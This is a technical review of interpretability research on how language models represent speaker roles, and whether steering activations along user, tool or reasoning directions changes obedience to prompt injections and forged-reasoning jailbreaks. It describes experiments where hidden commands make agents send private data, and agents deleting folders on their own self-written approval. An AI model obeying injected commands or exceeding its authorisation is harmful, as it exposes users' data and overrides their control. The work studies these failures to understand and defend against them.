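Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the floor. With τ = 5, a coordinate of 3 goes up to 5, and a coordinate of 8 stays where it is. Lu and colleagues set the floor close to the average for the default Assistant and applied it at 8 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. (Anthropic, in its own account of the work, puts the reduction at roughly 50%.)

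Setting a minimum for the user coordinate might suit simulators better than adding a fixed amount to it. This would leave a message unchanged if it was already user-like enough, which could reduce the excess doubt and mistakes.

The floor would need careful calibration. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. The model's default state fell below the English floor in all 30 other languages, so capping at that floor would alter ordinary replies. A user vector could also depend on language.

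A model can also drift along the axis while keeping its role as the one giving help. Lu and colleagues found that emotional and philosophical conversations moved models away from the Assistant end, whereas coding kept them near it. However, *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 models, reports drift in long coding sessions.

### What a persona keeps from the assistant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke such states into parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Many features have a recognisable meaning. They compared Gemma-3-4B answering as the default Assistant, playing one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story. The personas received many of the same user messages as the Assistant, plus a one-line system prompt.

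The personas shared many features with the Assistant. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, including the dog. Features for the Assistant's habits were almost absent from stories. The main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B.

Playing a persona mostly means adding what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. One of its features was active in 4% of the Assistant's samples, 45% of the teacher's and at least 97% of those for the other three personas. Suppressing it brings back the Assistant's manner, often with a preamble, as if the Assistant were trying to play the part. Random directions of similar strength never produced effects that the researchers class as Assistant-inducing.

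This suggests why the simulators are cooperative. A model told to play a user is playing a persona, and it may keep the habits of reassuring people and offering help, as the janitor and the dog did. This is a guess, because none of the four personas was a person seeking help from an assistant. Applying the same method to a simulated user, before and after steering along the user vector, would show whether steering removes those features or only masks them with a different style.

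### A change of role or a change of style?

There is good reason to think the vector Jeong and colleagues built contains more than style. Both reflections were in fairly formal prose, so the contrast was not between short, casual text and long, careful text. If adding the vector makes the model terse, the model must already have associated the user's viewpoint with terse writing.

However, the results mostly concern that association. The request test defines user-likeness by three qualities of style. In the tutoring task, steering improved the match in writing style but did not change the match in interaction. Even without steering, activation along the vector correlated at 0.52 with similarity in writing style and only 0.20 with similarity in interaction. The exits are the main evidence of something beyond style, but they came at the wrong times.

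We would expect all of this if the vector carries the model's stereotype of a user, someone who is brief, vague, unsure and quick to end the conversation. That stereotype is useful for simulating users, but it is different from the information about who is speaking that a model needs to distinguish two speakers.

Naous and colleagues have a test that measures role more directly. A simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A simulator that has switched to the assistant role gives the answer. A reply like "its beast" would score well for brevity and informality but fail this test. Running the test at each steering strength would show whether the vector makes the model act as the user or only write like one.

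A more basic test would check whether the model writes the user's turn or the assistant's. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes vectors trained on whole conversations to make a frozen base model behave as an assistant. When the vectors fail, the model often finishes its answer and then invents a user message. Vectors trained on little data produced assistant behaviour but resembled the token "user" more than the token "assistant", so a vector's resemblance to a role's token is a poor guide to the role it induces.

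In every steering test on Qwen, the model had instructions to do a user's job, which was to write a request, decide when to leave or act as a student. None steered the model in an ordinary chat where a user had just asked a question. In such a chat, a vector that changes the role itself should at some strength make the model write what the user might say next instead of answering. If the model only gives a brief, casual answer, the vector has changed only its style.

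## Does moving text along a role direction change whether the model obeys it?

Obedience is easier to score than style, because a model either carries out a command or doesn't. In gpt-oss-20b, moving a hidden command's activations toward the user role makes the model carry out the command far more often, and moving them toward the tool role almost stops it from doing so. A similar edit had no effect on a second model, and an edit meant to favour system instructions over a user's gave much less clear results.

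### A hidden command, edited toward the user

In July 2026, a small team in an AI safety training programme took the agent test of Ye and colleagues and added an edit to the model's activations. The agent had to summarise a web page containing a Wikipedia article, with a command to send private data to an outsider hidden in the middle. The team made two versions of the page, labelling the command as coming from the user in one and as tool output in the other. The labels imitated the role tags of other models, which gpt-oss-20b processes as ordinary text.

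The steering vector was the difference between the two versions' mean hidden states at layer 11, taken only at the command's tokens. The team then reran the tool-declared page with this vector added at the same tokens, scaled to a fraction of the hidden states' length. The agent worked through several steps, and an attack counted as successful if the data actually went out.

Without the edit, the attack almost never worked. Its success rate rose with every increase in the edit's strength and reached nearly 80%, with 50 runs at each strength. Steering the user-declared command toward the tool role reduced success to nearly 0.

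Ye and colleagues had found a similar range without editing activations. Across 1,000 attempts to extract data, success rose from 2% for the commands with the lowest Userness to 70% for those with the highest. But those commands came with different framings, which might affect obedience in ways unrelated to Userness. The steering experiment changes the internal states but keeps the text the same.

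The edit also leaves the declaration in place, so later tokens can still attend to the line that labels the command as tool output. At high edit strengths, the agent usually obeys the command anyway. This suggests that a declaration affects obedience largely through the activations at the command's own tokens.

The rise in the success rate is better evidence than the fall. A damaged model doesn't complete the several coherent steps needed to send a file to a particular address, so damage can't explain a success rate of 80%. Damage could explain a rate near 0, because an agent that can't read the command can't follow it.

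### Limits of the experiment

The 50 runs apparently repeat one command in one article, so they measure how much the model's behaviour varies from run to run. They put the true rate for that page between about 67% and 89%, but are weak evidence about other commands. The team tested a random vector in only 20 runs per strength. Even if this control never succeeded, its true rate could still be 16%, though that is far below 80%.

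The vector is also derived from declarations. A vector derived from real user and tool tags might be weaker, because a false declaration explicitly describes this particular command, whereas a tag covers the whole page.

The team scaled its steps to the length of the activation vector, not to the distance between the command's activations under the two declared roles. If the attack works only when the steps are several times that distance, the experiment has put the command in a state that no role declaration would produce.

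To check that the edit changed the model's reading of the role, the team trained a role probe at layer 14. Userness came close to 1 with a step of less than half the state's length. But the team itself says this result is expected, and the probe reads the stream only three layers after the edit, where most of the added vector is probably still present. A more independent check would be to ask the model, in a separate run, who had written the command.

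There was also no test of whether an agent can still do ordinary tasks, such as summarising a page, when the page's text is steered toward the tool role. Without that test, we can't tell whether the steering would be usable as a defence.

The team did not try to steer toward reasoning, which Mogford and others had attempted without reliably changing behaviour. It argued that the vector would do little, because its method extracts only the effect of role labels and a model relies more on style than on labels to identify its own reasoning. It also expected a vector built from paraphrases to capture too much besides role.

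The second point is sound, but the first would also rule out the user vector, which worked even though style outweighs tags for user text too. Nobody seems to have built a reasoning vector from declarations, which would have been easy to try with the same pages.

### A second model

Russinovich (2026) ran a related test on two models in *CounterSteer*. The main direction in that paper is the average state on hidden commands the model followed minus the average on those it resisted, so it is not a role direction. Russinovich also tested, on its own, a user–tool axis taken from a role probe.

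In gpt-oss-20b, steering along the role axis alone changed how often attacks succeeded, and the axis overlapped substantially with the direction based on behaviour. Successful attacks had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers examined. These findings support the July result and come from different texts and a different way of finding the direction.

In Qwen3-30B, moving text along the role axis had no effect on attack success, but moving it along the behavioural direction at the same strength did have one. Userness didn't predict attack success in that model either. Tests on three other models either left out the role axis or were inconclusive.

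The null result in Qwen doesn't rule out a role direction that affects obedience. The axis came from a probe, and a difference of means like the one that worked in gpt-oss-20b remains untested in Qwen. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the tool tag also shifted the readings of user text much less in a Qwen model of this size than in gpt-oss-20b, so a probe trained on tags may have had a weaker signal to learn from.

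Models also differ in how they respond to claims of authority, which is a reason to expect the effect of a vector made from declarations to vary between models. Russinovich tested the same commands with increasingly forceful framings. gpt-oss-20b complied more as the claimed authority increased, but Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air complied most at a level below the most forceful one.

*CounterSteer* tests its edits on ordinary tasks, which the July experiment did not do. For gpt-oss-20b, the final edit subtracts a blend of the behavioural direction and a small amount of the role axis from the activations for all tool output. With this edit, the model completed harmless agent tasks at 94.4% of its normal rate. When the edited text contained test questions, scores on school maths didn't change, but multiple-choice scores fell by 10.8 points and a measure of instruction-following fell by 15.2.

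Edits of the same size along two random directions hurt performance on the agent tasks more than the fitted edit did. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from the size of the edit, and an equally large pure role edit would probably do similar harm. Random directions didn't raise attack success in any of the controls, so large disturbances don't generally make models obey hidden commands.

### System instructions against user instructions

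Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obey its system prompt when the user contradicts it. In a typical prompt, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user message required fewer than five. Some of the 120,000 prompts set system against user in this way. Others put both instructions in the user message and attributed them to people of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority of professionals.

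The model usually followed the user's instruction over the system's, but it often followed the majority's over the minority's. Zeng measured how much each instruction's tokens contributed, through the attention heads, to the first word of the reply. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.5% of prompts, and the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%.

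Linear probes on the state at the last prompt token predicted whether the model would follow the first instruction, the second or neither, with an AUROC above 0.89 for every kind of conflict. These probes predict the model's behavior rather than who is speaking.

Zeng tried to strengthen the system prompt's influence by using the model's tendency to defer to majorities. To make the steering vector, Zeng averaged the output of layer 12's feed-forward part (the component that processes each token separately) on majority–minority prompts and subtracted the average on system–user prompts. Zeng then added this vector at the last token of new system–user prompts.

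| System asks for | User asks for | Effect of stronger steering | Moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 words | At least 30 words | Shorter answers, then nonsense | System |
| At least 30 words | Under 5 words | Shorter answers | User |
| "like" at least 10 times | "like" under 2 times | From 4 uses to 20 | System |
| "like" under 2 times | "like" at least 10 times | 339 uses | User |

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gave the instruction. In the first and third rows, the model began close to the user's request and moved toward the system's, so the vector doesn't simply reinforce the instruction the model already favoured.

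The examples also fit a less interesting explanation, that the vector shortens answers and makes the model repeat "like" regardless of who asks for it. The 339 uses of "like" come from one phrase repeated over and over, and a broken model can satisfy a request for repetition by accident. At the highest strength in the first row, the model no longer gave a usable answer about the capital of China.

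A random vector of the same length also shortened the answers in the first row at high strengths. Zeng interprets this as a sign that random steering can increase instruction-following too, but the answers could also have become shorter because the model lost fluency, and word counts can't show which happened. The random vector changed nothing in the second row because the answers were already about one word long.

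Steering can have odd results. In one example, the system prompt required French and the user asked for English, and the steered model replied in English that it could only respond in French.

### Why the results differ

The July team compared the same command under two claims about who was speaking. Zeng compared two kinds of prompt, which differ in where the instructions appear, how they are worded and whether anyone mentions a majority. The hope was that the difference between the two averages would represent obeying the system, which neither average does alone. The probes suggested that it didn't, because the directions that predicted obedience in system–user conflicts were nearly at right angles to those for social conflicts.

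A better contrast does help. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used the same model and also steered at layer 12, but in the residual stream. They trained a probe for each of four conflicts to predict which side would win, then averaged the four probes' directions. Steering along the average raised compliance with the system from 13% to 53%. At a lower strength, the average gave 40% compliance, while the individual directions gave 11% to 26%.

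These figures rightly exclude broken replies. Under one setting, the raw score was 28% even though 98% of the replies were repetition loops. The automatic checks could still be wrong. In one example, the system prompt specified the present tense and the user specified the past, but the steered model answered in the future tense, which the checker counted as present.

Each conflict was tested in both directions, with the competing instructions swapped, which helps distinguish a preference for following the system from a preference for one kind of output. For list formats and opening words, steering made the model follow the system whichever version it asked for. For JSON (a data format) against plain English, compliance reached 85% when the system asked for plain English but stayed near zero when it asked for JSON. The results for tense were just as lopsided. In those two conflicts, the vector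 may have been pushing the model toward one kind of output, much as Zeng's did.

The difference of means with a covariance correction was the direction that best separated the outcomes, but it steered poorly, raising compliance only to 16% and adding refusals and repetition. It was also almost perpendicular to the plain difference of means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 across layers, so the angle between the two directions can be far larger than the 39 degrees in the earlier worked example. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain difference.

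The successful vector is derived from which instruction the model followed, so it isn't a role direction. It may change which of two speakers the model obeys without changing how the model identifies either of them.

By the last token of a prompt, the model has processed both the system and user instructions, and a single state has to carry information about both. A vector added there favours the system instruction only if it represents something like "follow the system", since a vector that represents "follow instructions" would favour both instructions.

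Editing the activations at a command's own tokens singles out that command, whatever the vector represents. A vector representing "this is an instruction", like the one Yu and colleagues built, could also have made the hidden command more effective. The July result therefore looks specific to a role partly because the team chose which tokens to edit. It doesn't establish that the vector represents a speaker, and that question is part of the dispute over causation.

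In a follow-up, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a model obey the system over the user by choosing which tokens to edit, without using a role direction. After the model read the prompt, they multiplied the cached values by 3.5 at the system's instruction and by 0.25 at the user's, in the attention heads where the user's instruction had more influence. In one set of conflicts between the two instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system rose from 7% to 84%.

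In the social conflicts, swapping the factors to weaken the chief executive's instruction and strengthen the intern's cut obedience to the chief executive from 42% to 15%. The method strengthened the system's instruction without changing how the model represented its source. A cruder version that rescales whole messages lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6, presumably because it also weakens the user's question.

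The two experiments also measure different outcomes. In the July experiment, the hidden command was to send private data, which takes several correct actions that the user's request for a summary doesn't call for. The agent could follow that command and still summarise the page. The constraints in Zeng's system–user test concern length, repetition and language, which strong steering can change while it damages the text. These constraints also conflict, so obeying one more means obeying the other less. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and Zeng's test is weak evidence about role directions either way.

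### What a test of user against assistant would need

No experiment appears to have tested this for the user and assistant roles. Jeong and colleagues steer every token, so their edit can't give one passage a different speaker from the rest, and they measure whether the model writes like a user. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* comes closer to testing how the model reads text. Its steering vector changes whether the model claims to have written a text, and can make it claim to be something it isn't. But the study measures what the model says about itself, not whether it obeys the text.

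The July design doesn't transfer directly to user and assistant roles, because assistant text differs from user text in more than authority. If a model's earlier turn contains "translate the second paragraph", the model may well translate it, because the sentence reads like its own plan. The test therefore needs a sentence whose effect depends on whether the user or the assistant said it.

Permission is a good test case. Suppose an agent must ask before it deletes a folder, and the words "Yes, go ahead" appear in the conversation. They authorise the deletion if they are in a user message, but not if the agent wrote them itself earlier. An agent that acts on its own "Yes, go ahead" makes the mistake that Ye and colleagues describe in Claude.

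An experimenter could put many such sentences in both real user tags and real assistant tags, at matched positions, and compute the difference between the mean activations of their tokens in the two roles. The test would then edit only the tokens of new sentences. Moving the agent's own "Yes, go ahead" toward the user role should produce more deletions, and moving a real user's approval toward the assistant role should make the agent wait or ask again.

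The experiment would also need sentences that forbid the action. If the agent has written "No, leave it alone", moving that text toward the user role should make the agent more likely to obey it, so it should delete less often. A vector that merely makes the agent more willing to act would make it delete more often. The experimenter could also ask the model who gave the answer, to tell whether the edit changed the perceived speaker or only gave the sentence more authority.

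A complete test would also include random vectors of the same size as a control, several models, and ordinary conversations. The conversations are especially important because an edit that makes a model treat its own words as a user's could also make it start answering itself.

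## Do these edits show that role representations cause the behaviour?

Ye and colleagues claim that a model follows injected text because it misidentifies the text's role. On this account, a cue such as writing style or a role declaration makes the model represent the text as coming from a more trusted speaker, and that representation causes it to comply. The evidence for the first step is strong in the models they tested. The second step is harder to establish, because the same cue could change the role representation but cause compliance by some other route.

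Mogford compares the role probe to a thermometer. Its reading is real and predicts who is ill, but cooling the thermometer cures nobody.

The dispute is about cases where a model treats tool text as user text, or user text as its own reasoning. It does not cover confusion between user and assistant text.

### Compliance rises with the role reading

Part of the evidence for the second step comes from 1,000 agent trials on gpt-oss-20b, in which success rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% to 70%. Each trial paired one of the 212 framings with one of ten Wikipedia articles, both drawn at random.

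Ye and colleagues made the same comparison for forged reasoning in user messages. They took 313 harmful requests and attached a forgery to each, once in its original style and once reworded, for 626 attempts. The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

The second range is wider but weaker evidence. Rewording lowers CoTness so sharply that sorting by CoTness largely separates the originals from the rewordings. Success would rise across the groups even if it depended only on whether someone had reworded the forgery. It's hard to calculate how much of the rise this explains, because the paper reports that the original forgeries succeeded on this model more than 80% of the time in one experiment and 61% of the time in another.

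Their experiment changed one feature of the forgeries at a time. The success rate fell roughly in line with CoTness, from 61% for the originals to 42% without the phrase "The user", 26% with normal sentence structure and 10% after full rewording. But every step changed the text, which could have affected CoTness and the success rate separately.

A direction can predict a behaviour well without changing it when edited. Russinovich found a "prohibition" direction that cleanly separated successful from failed attacks in new examples, but steering along it left the success rate at about 30%. Russinovich concludes that the direction encodes the outcome of the model's decision and does not contribute to it.

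### Role readings when harmless text shares the template

A role reading could also look predictive because attacks come in a different format from harmless text. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, removed this difference by putting 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless documents in the same template, with separate fields for the user's task and outside content. Their results don't test whether the model represents tool text as user text, because the whole template is in a user message and the role reading they used is the Systemness of the outside content.

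| Systemness, AUROC | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks against harmless text | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Successful attacks against harmless text | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Failed attacks against harmless text | 0.631 | 0.757 |

Every figure compares attacks with harmless text. None measures how well Systemness separates successful attacks from failed ones, the comparison Ye and colleagues make with their quantiles. The gap between the second and third rows does suggest that successful attacks tend to score higher, clearly in Qwen but only slightly in Gemma.

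The commands also differ between attacks, so wording, length or type of attack could explain the gap. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that include an extra directive presenting the command as authoritative. This directive might also raise Systemness. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successes in Gemma but only 53 of the 800 in Qwen. Since the gap is larger in Qwen, the directive can't be the main explanation there.

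Other internal signals gave different results. A classifier trained to recognise injections detected failed attacks better than successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.898 and 0.637 in Qwen, presumably because a model often refuses the attacks it recognises. The shift in the model's attention from the user's task to the outside content was the best signal for successful attacks, with AUROCs of 0.949 in Qwen and 0.887 in Gemma. This shift is probably closer to the final response than the role reading is, so its higher score isn't evidence against role misreading as an earlier cause.

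Gupta and Tembey cite a result from another team that is more of a problem for the claim that role misreading explains prompt injection in general. In 47% of 634 turns where a probe in Qwen3-8B detected an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. This suggests that a model can obey an injected command without mistaking it for one from its user.

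### A replication with two inconclusive edits

Mogford's replication, run on a single consumer graphics card, gave results in the same direction as the original. Mogford then edited the activations directly, steering gpt-oss-20b along the probe's reasoning direction without changing any text. The test used 16 harmful requests with forged reasoning, in original and reworded versions, and a language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

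Steering barely changed compliance. In one comparison, it brought the CoTness of both the original and reworded forgeries to about 0.93, yet the model still complied with 75% of the originals and 25% of the reworded ones. This looked like good evidence that CoTness has no effect on compliance.

Mogford then ran a *positive control*, an edit that should work if the method works at all. It steered along the difference between activations for successful attacks and those for refused ones. Steering the reworded forgeries toward compliance changed their success rate from 25% to 19%, and steering the originals toward refusal changed theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 requests, these are changes of one and two requests. The method had failed to change behaviour even along a direction built to change it, so its failure along the role direction meant very little, and Mogford withdrew the conclusion.

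The positive control was itself uncertain. A direction can distinguish successes from failures without influencing either, as Russinovich's prohibition direction illustrates, so Mogford's steering method might have worked with a better direction.

Patching had a stronger effect. At layers 8, 12 and 16, Mogford replaced the model's states for the original forgery with its states for a reworded version that it had refused. Success fell from 75% to 25%, and the replies stayed coherent. But a random change of the same size reduced success just as much.

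To test the role component alone, Mogford patched only the part of each state in the probe's four-dimensional role subspace. That change was too small to affect behaviour, so Mogford amplified it and compared it with an equally amplified change in a random four-dimensional subspace. The two amplified changes reduced success by similar amounts (p = 0.6).

With 16 requests, this comparison could easily miss a real difference. If one edit left four successes and the other left eight, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.27. The patch also ran in the less informative direction, since damage alone can stop a model from complying. Patching the original forgery's states into the reworded run would be a better test.

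Mogford mentions two other clues that role confusion merely accompanies the real cause. One is that about 95% of the difference between original and reworded forgeries lies outside the role subspace. This is weak evidence. If the 95% refers to squared length, the four-dimensional role subspace holds about 5% of the difference, dozens of times more than four random dimensions out of several thousand would. A small component can also have a large effect on behaviour.

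The other, more serious clue is that in the replication, CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. We would expect this if rewording had produced most of the original correlation.

### Declarations as an instrument

Charles Ye, commenting as charlescye, replied that Mogford had tested a different causal claim from the paper's. The paper claims that misreading a role causes obedience. It doesn't claim that the model uses the probe's direction, which is a downstream measurement, so editing along that direction might do nothing even if the paper's claim is true. Ye added that the team had also tried steering, and that the early results were promising but hadn't proved robust.

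Ye and colleagues can't directly control the cause they want to test, so they use *instrumental variables*, a method from economics. The researcher finds something that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Ye's example is a 2001 paper by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on whether good institutions make countries richer. Nobody can assign institutions to countries at random, so the economists used death rates among early European settlers, which had influenced the institutions that colonisers set up. If those death rates affect modern incomes only through institutions, economists can use the link between death rates and incomes to estimate the effect of institutions.

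In the agent experiment, the instrument is the framing around the command, the suspected cause is the role the model perceives, and the outcome is whether the agent sends the data. Userness measures the perceived role imperfectly.

When the command stays fixed and the framing varies, Userness is correlated with success. Ye considers three explanations: the perceived role causes obedience, obedience causes the perceived role, or a third factor causes both. Ye rules out the second because the researchers measure Userness before the model generates anything.

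A third factor would have to vary with the real role tags when the text is identical, since the probe learned from such data. It would also have to influence compliance and be something that false declarations can change. Ye argues that any realistic factor meeting all three conditions is either role identity or a component of it.

The timing argument is slightly weak because, although the model writes its response after the measurement, its internal states may already reflect a decision to comply by the time it has read most of the command. Russinovich's prohibition direction seems to be an example. But this objection applies here only if the early decision shows up on an axis that the probe learned from role tags in ordinary web text, which seems unlikely.

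The last step has a bigger gap, because it assumes that a single internal factor explains both Userness and compliance. A framing could instead raise Userness through one internal factor and compliance through another. The framing would then be the common cause of both, and neither factor would have to meet all three of Ye's conditions.

### Can a declaration change compliance by another route?

Economists call the assumption that an instrument has no other route to the outcome the *exclusion restriction*. A framing could violate it in several ways. For example, the framing with the lowest Userness puts the command inside the arguments of a tool call, where a model might ignore it, whoever wrote it, because it looks like a search query. A header borrowed from another model's chat format might make the command look like the start of a new message, and so like the next thing to answer.

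A declaration might also lead the model to treat a false claim as true without changing the role it assigns to the text. Suppose a web page includes a false note that the user wants a file sent somewhere. The model could correctly represent the note as part of a web page and still treat it as true.

Such violations matter because an instrumental-variable estimate attributes the instrument's entire effect to the suspected cause. In the simplest version, with S for the success rate and U for average Userness under each declaration, the estimate is

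$$\text{effect of Userness} = \frac{S_{\text{user}} - S_{\text{tool}}}{U_{\text{user}} - U_{\text{tool}}}$$

If user declarations raised success by 30 percentage points and Userness by 40, the estimate would be 0.75 points of success per point of Userness. If half of the rise in success was not due to the change in Userness, the true figure would be 0.375, but we could not detect the error from these four averages.

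Ye and colleagues don't report an estimate of this kind. They fit a logistic regression that predicts success from Userness and the declared role. Userness has a large effect, with a coefficient of 6.01 when it is measured from 0 to 1, so ten more percentage points of Userness multiply the odds of success by about 1.8. But the declared role also matters at a given level of Userness. For a command with 30% Userness, the regression implies a success rate of about 62% when the declared role is user and 27% when it is tool.

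The regression can't distinguish two explanations of this result. Declarations may affect compliance by a second route, or Userness may be a noisy measure of the perceived role. Userness probably is noisy, since it comes from a linear probe at one layer and is averaged over the command's tokens. The declaration would then predict whatever part of the perceived role the probe missed.

Other results from the experiment do support Ye's interpretation. Userness predicts success even among framings that all declare the user, and some of these framings differ only in formatting and spacing. A change in spacing is unlikely to lead a model to infer that its user wants something. But it could make the command stand out more, so this comparison isn't a perfect test either.

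The argument also depends on the model, since Userness didn't predict success in Russinovich's tests on Qwen3-30B. Even when measured relative to the legitimate record beside each command, Userness differed between successful and failed attacks by at most 0.16 in log-odds, and in the wrong direction. Something other than the measured role must determine which attacks succeed in that model.

For forged reasoning, Ye concedes that other explanations are harder to rule out, because rewording changes many things at once. Ye also suggests that CoTness may vary too little within a single style to predict success there. That is plausible, but it means the experiment can't separate role from style.

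An alternative explanation is that the original style makes the forged argument more convincing. Ye and colleagues tested this with forgeries that justify compliance on absurd grounds, such as the user wearing a green shirt. These succeeded 60% of the time and plausible justifications 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly matters. The model might still be continuing in a familiar style and repeating the forgery's conclusion, without representing the forgery as its own reasoning.

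The successful steering from tool toward user avoids part of the problem because it changes the activations but not the text. However, the steering vector comes from declarations. If a user declaration also makes the command look like a new message or like something the user approves of, the vector will contain those effects too.

How much this matters depends on what we count as a role. Looking like an instruction, having authority and coming from the user all occur together in ordinary chats, and Ye would accept any of them as a component of role identity. The evidence from gpt-oss-20b fits the broad claim that at least one of these properties causes obedience. We would need evidence that separates the properties to support the narrower claim that the model obeys because it misidentifies the speaker.

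### When an edit creates the pathway it seems to reveal

Even an edit that changes behaviour in the expected way can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the first and third units hold x and the second holds 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit is *disconnected*, because the output does not depend on it. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but never varies.

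Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the component from a run on 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so the patched state is

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had changed the input. The network normally uses the third unit, but the patch left that unit at 1. Instead, the patch activated the dormant unit, using a difference that exists only in the disconnected unit. The matching output wrongly makes it look as though the network stores its input along the patched direction.

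Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on sentences where it has to choose between two names. They patched along a direction in the hidden units of one layer's feed-forward part, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%, and replacing all of that layer's hidden units slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with reductions of 141% before and 128% after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. (A reduction above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name.)

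Most role edits act on the residual stream, which is less prone to this illusion because everything the model computes at a token passes through it, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's stream that leaves all later components unaffected. A weaker form of the problem is still possible, because a role direction could combine a part that varies with the role but doesn't affect obedience with a part that hardly varies in normal text but strongly affects obedience when an edit changes it.

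Using a difference of means offers some protection against activating dormant directions. If the user and tool averages are equal along such a direction, their difference has no component along it, apart from sampling noise. A probe's weights can have such a component, as in the earlier example where editing along them also moved an entry with the same average for both roles. Even a difference of means can activate unusual pathways if the step is much larger than the real gap between the roles.

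Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such effects illusions. They regard them as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. In the three-unit network, they show that even the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the input, fails a version of the test. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves only a fifth of the effect. (If we rescale what is left to length one, both directions reduce to the same vector and both pass, so this network is too simple to settle whether the test is sound.)

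Wu and colleagues also warn against drawing strong causal conclusions from activations alone, and against testing a learned direction on the examples used to find it. Both warnings apply to role directions, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. In Yu and colleagues' component patches, the two runs also require different tools, so they describe the patches as a test of sensitivity along the role direction rather than a pure change of role.

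The distinction matters less for someone who only wants a defence. An edit that stops a model from following instructions in web pages is useful even if it works through a pathway the model never normally uses. But the edit's success would then be poor evidence that the same pathway makes the unedited model follow those instructions.

### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test needs a positive control. For declarations, the experimenter could copy all the states at the command's tokens from the run on a user-declared page into the run on the tool-declared page, since the command is the same on both pages and the tokens line up. If this full transplant doesn't raise the success rate, a null result from a smaller edit at the same place can't be interpreted.

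The random control should use many random directions and match the role edit in size, tokens and layers. It is most informative when the role edit is supposed to increase obedience, which damage to the model seldom does. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 25% one with 80% power requires about 58 independent commands in each condition.

The text, including the declaration, must be the same with and without the edit, because a difference in wording could have its own effect. The outcome should be something the model does, such as sending a file, and not just a higher Userness score.

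With these controls in place, an experimenter could test the exclusion restriction. Suppose the agent obeys 60% of commands with a user declaration and 5% with a tool declaration. The experimenter keeps the user declaration in the prompt but resets the role component at the command's tokens to its value under the tool declaration. If obedience falls to 5%, and matched random resets leave it near 60%, the declaration works almost entirely through that component. If obedience falls only to 35%, the component accounts for 25 of the 55 points, and the declaration also affects the model's behaviour in some other way.

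## At which layers and tokens does a role edit work?

A probe can identify a role almost perfectly at a layer where editing that role has little effect. In one test by Yu and colleagues on Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, a probe classified the roles without error by layer 4, but edits at the last token of the prompt did little before layer 18. The choice of tokens and the source of the direction mattered as much as the layer.

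In this work, "role" means whether a command is an instruction to carry out or data to work on, so the results apply to the user and assistant roles only by analogy.

### Tool choice changes only from layer 18

To find the layers where an edit matters, Yu and colleagues used 100 pairs of user requests. One request in each pair needed a weather tool and the other a calculator, and the model had to answer with the tool's name. While the model processed the calculator request, they replaced its state at the last token with the state from the weather request, one layer at a time. They then repeated the swap with only the coordinate along the role direction, and again with everything except that coordinate. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model switched to the weather tool.

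| Layer | Whole state swapped | Role coordinate only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Swapping the whole state at layers 8 to 16 also has no effect, so the failure of early edits is not specific to the role coordinate. At those layers, no information at that token determines the choice of tool yet, presumably because later layers can still read the request from its own tokens and overwrite the edit.

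The step between layers 16 and 18 is also less sharp than it looks in the table. When the model had six tools to choose from, swapping the whole state changed 26% of choices at layer 16, 68% at layer 18 and 95% at layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of a whole-state swap jumps between layers 14 and 16. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) points to a similar depth by comparing attention patterns on prompts with and without conflicting instructions. The heads that differ most are around layers 19–23 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18–22 in Llama-3.1-8B.

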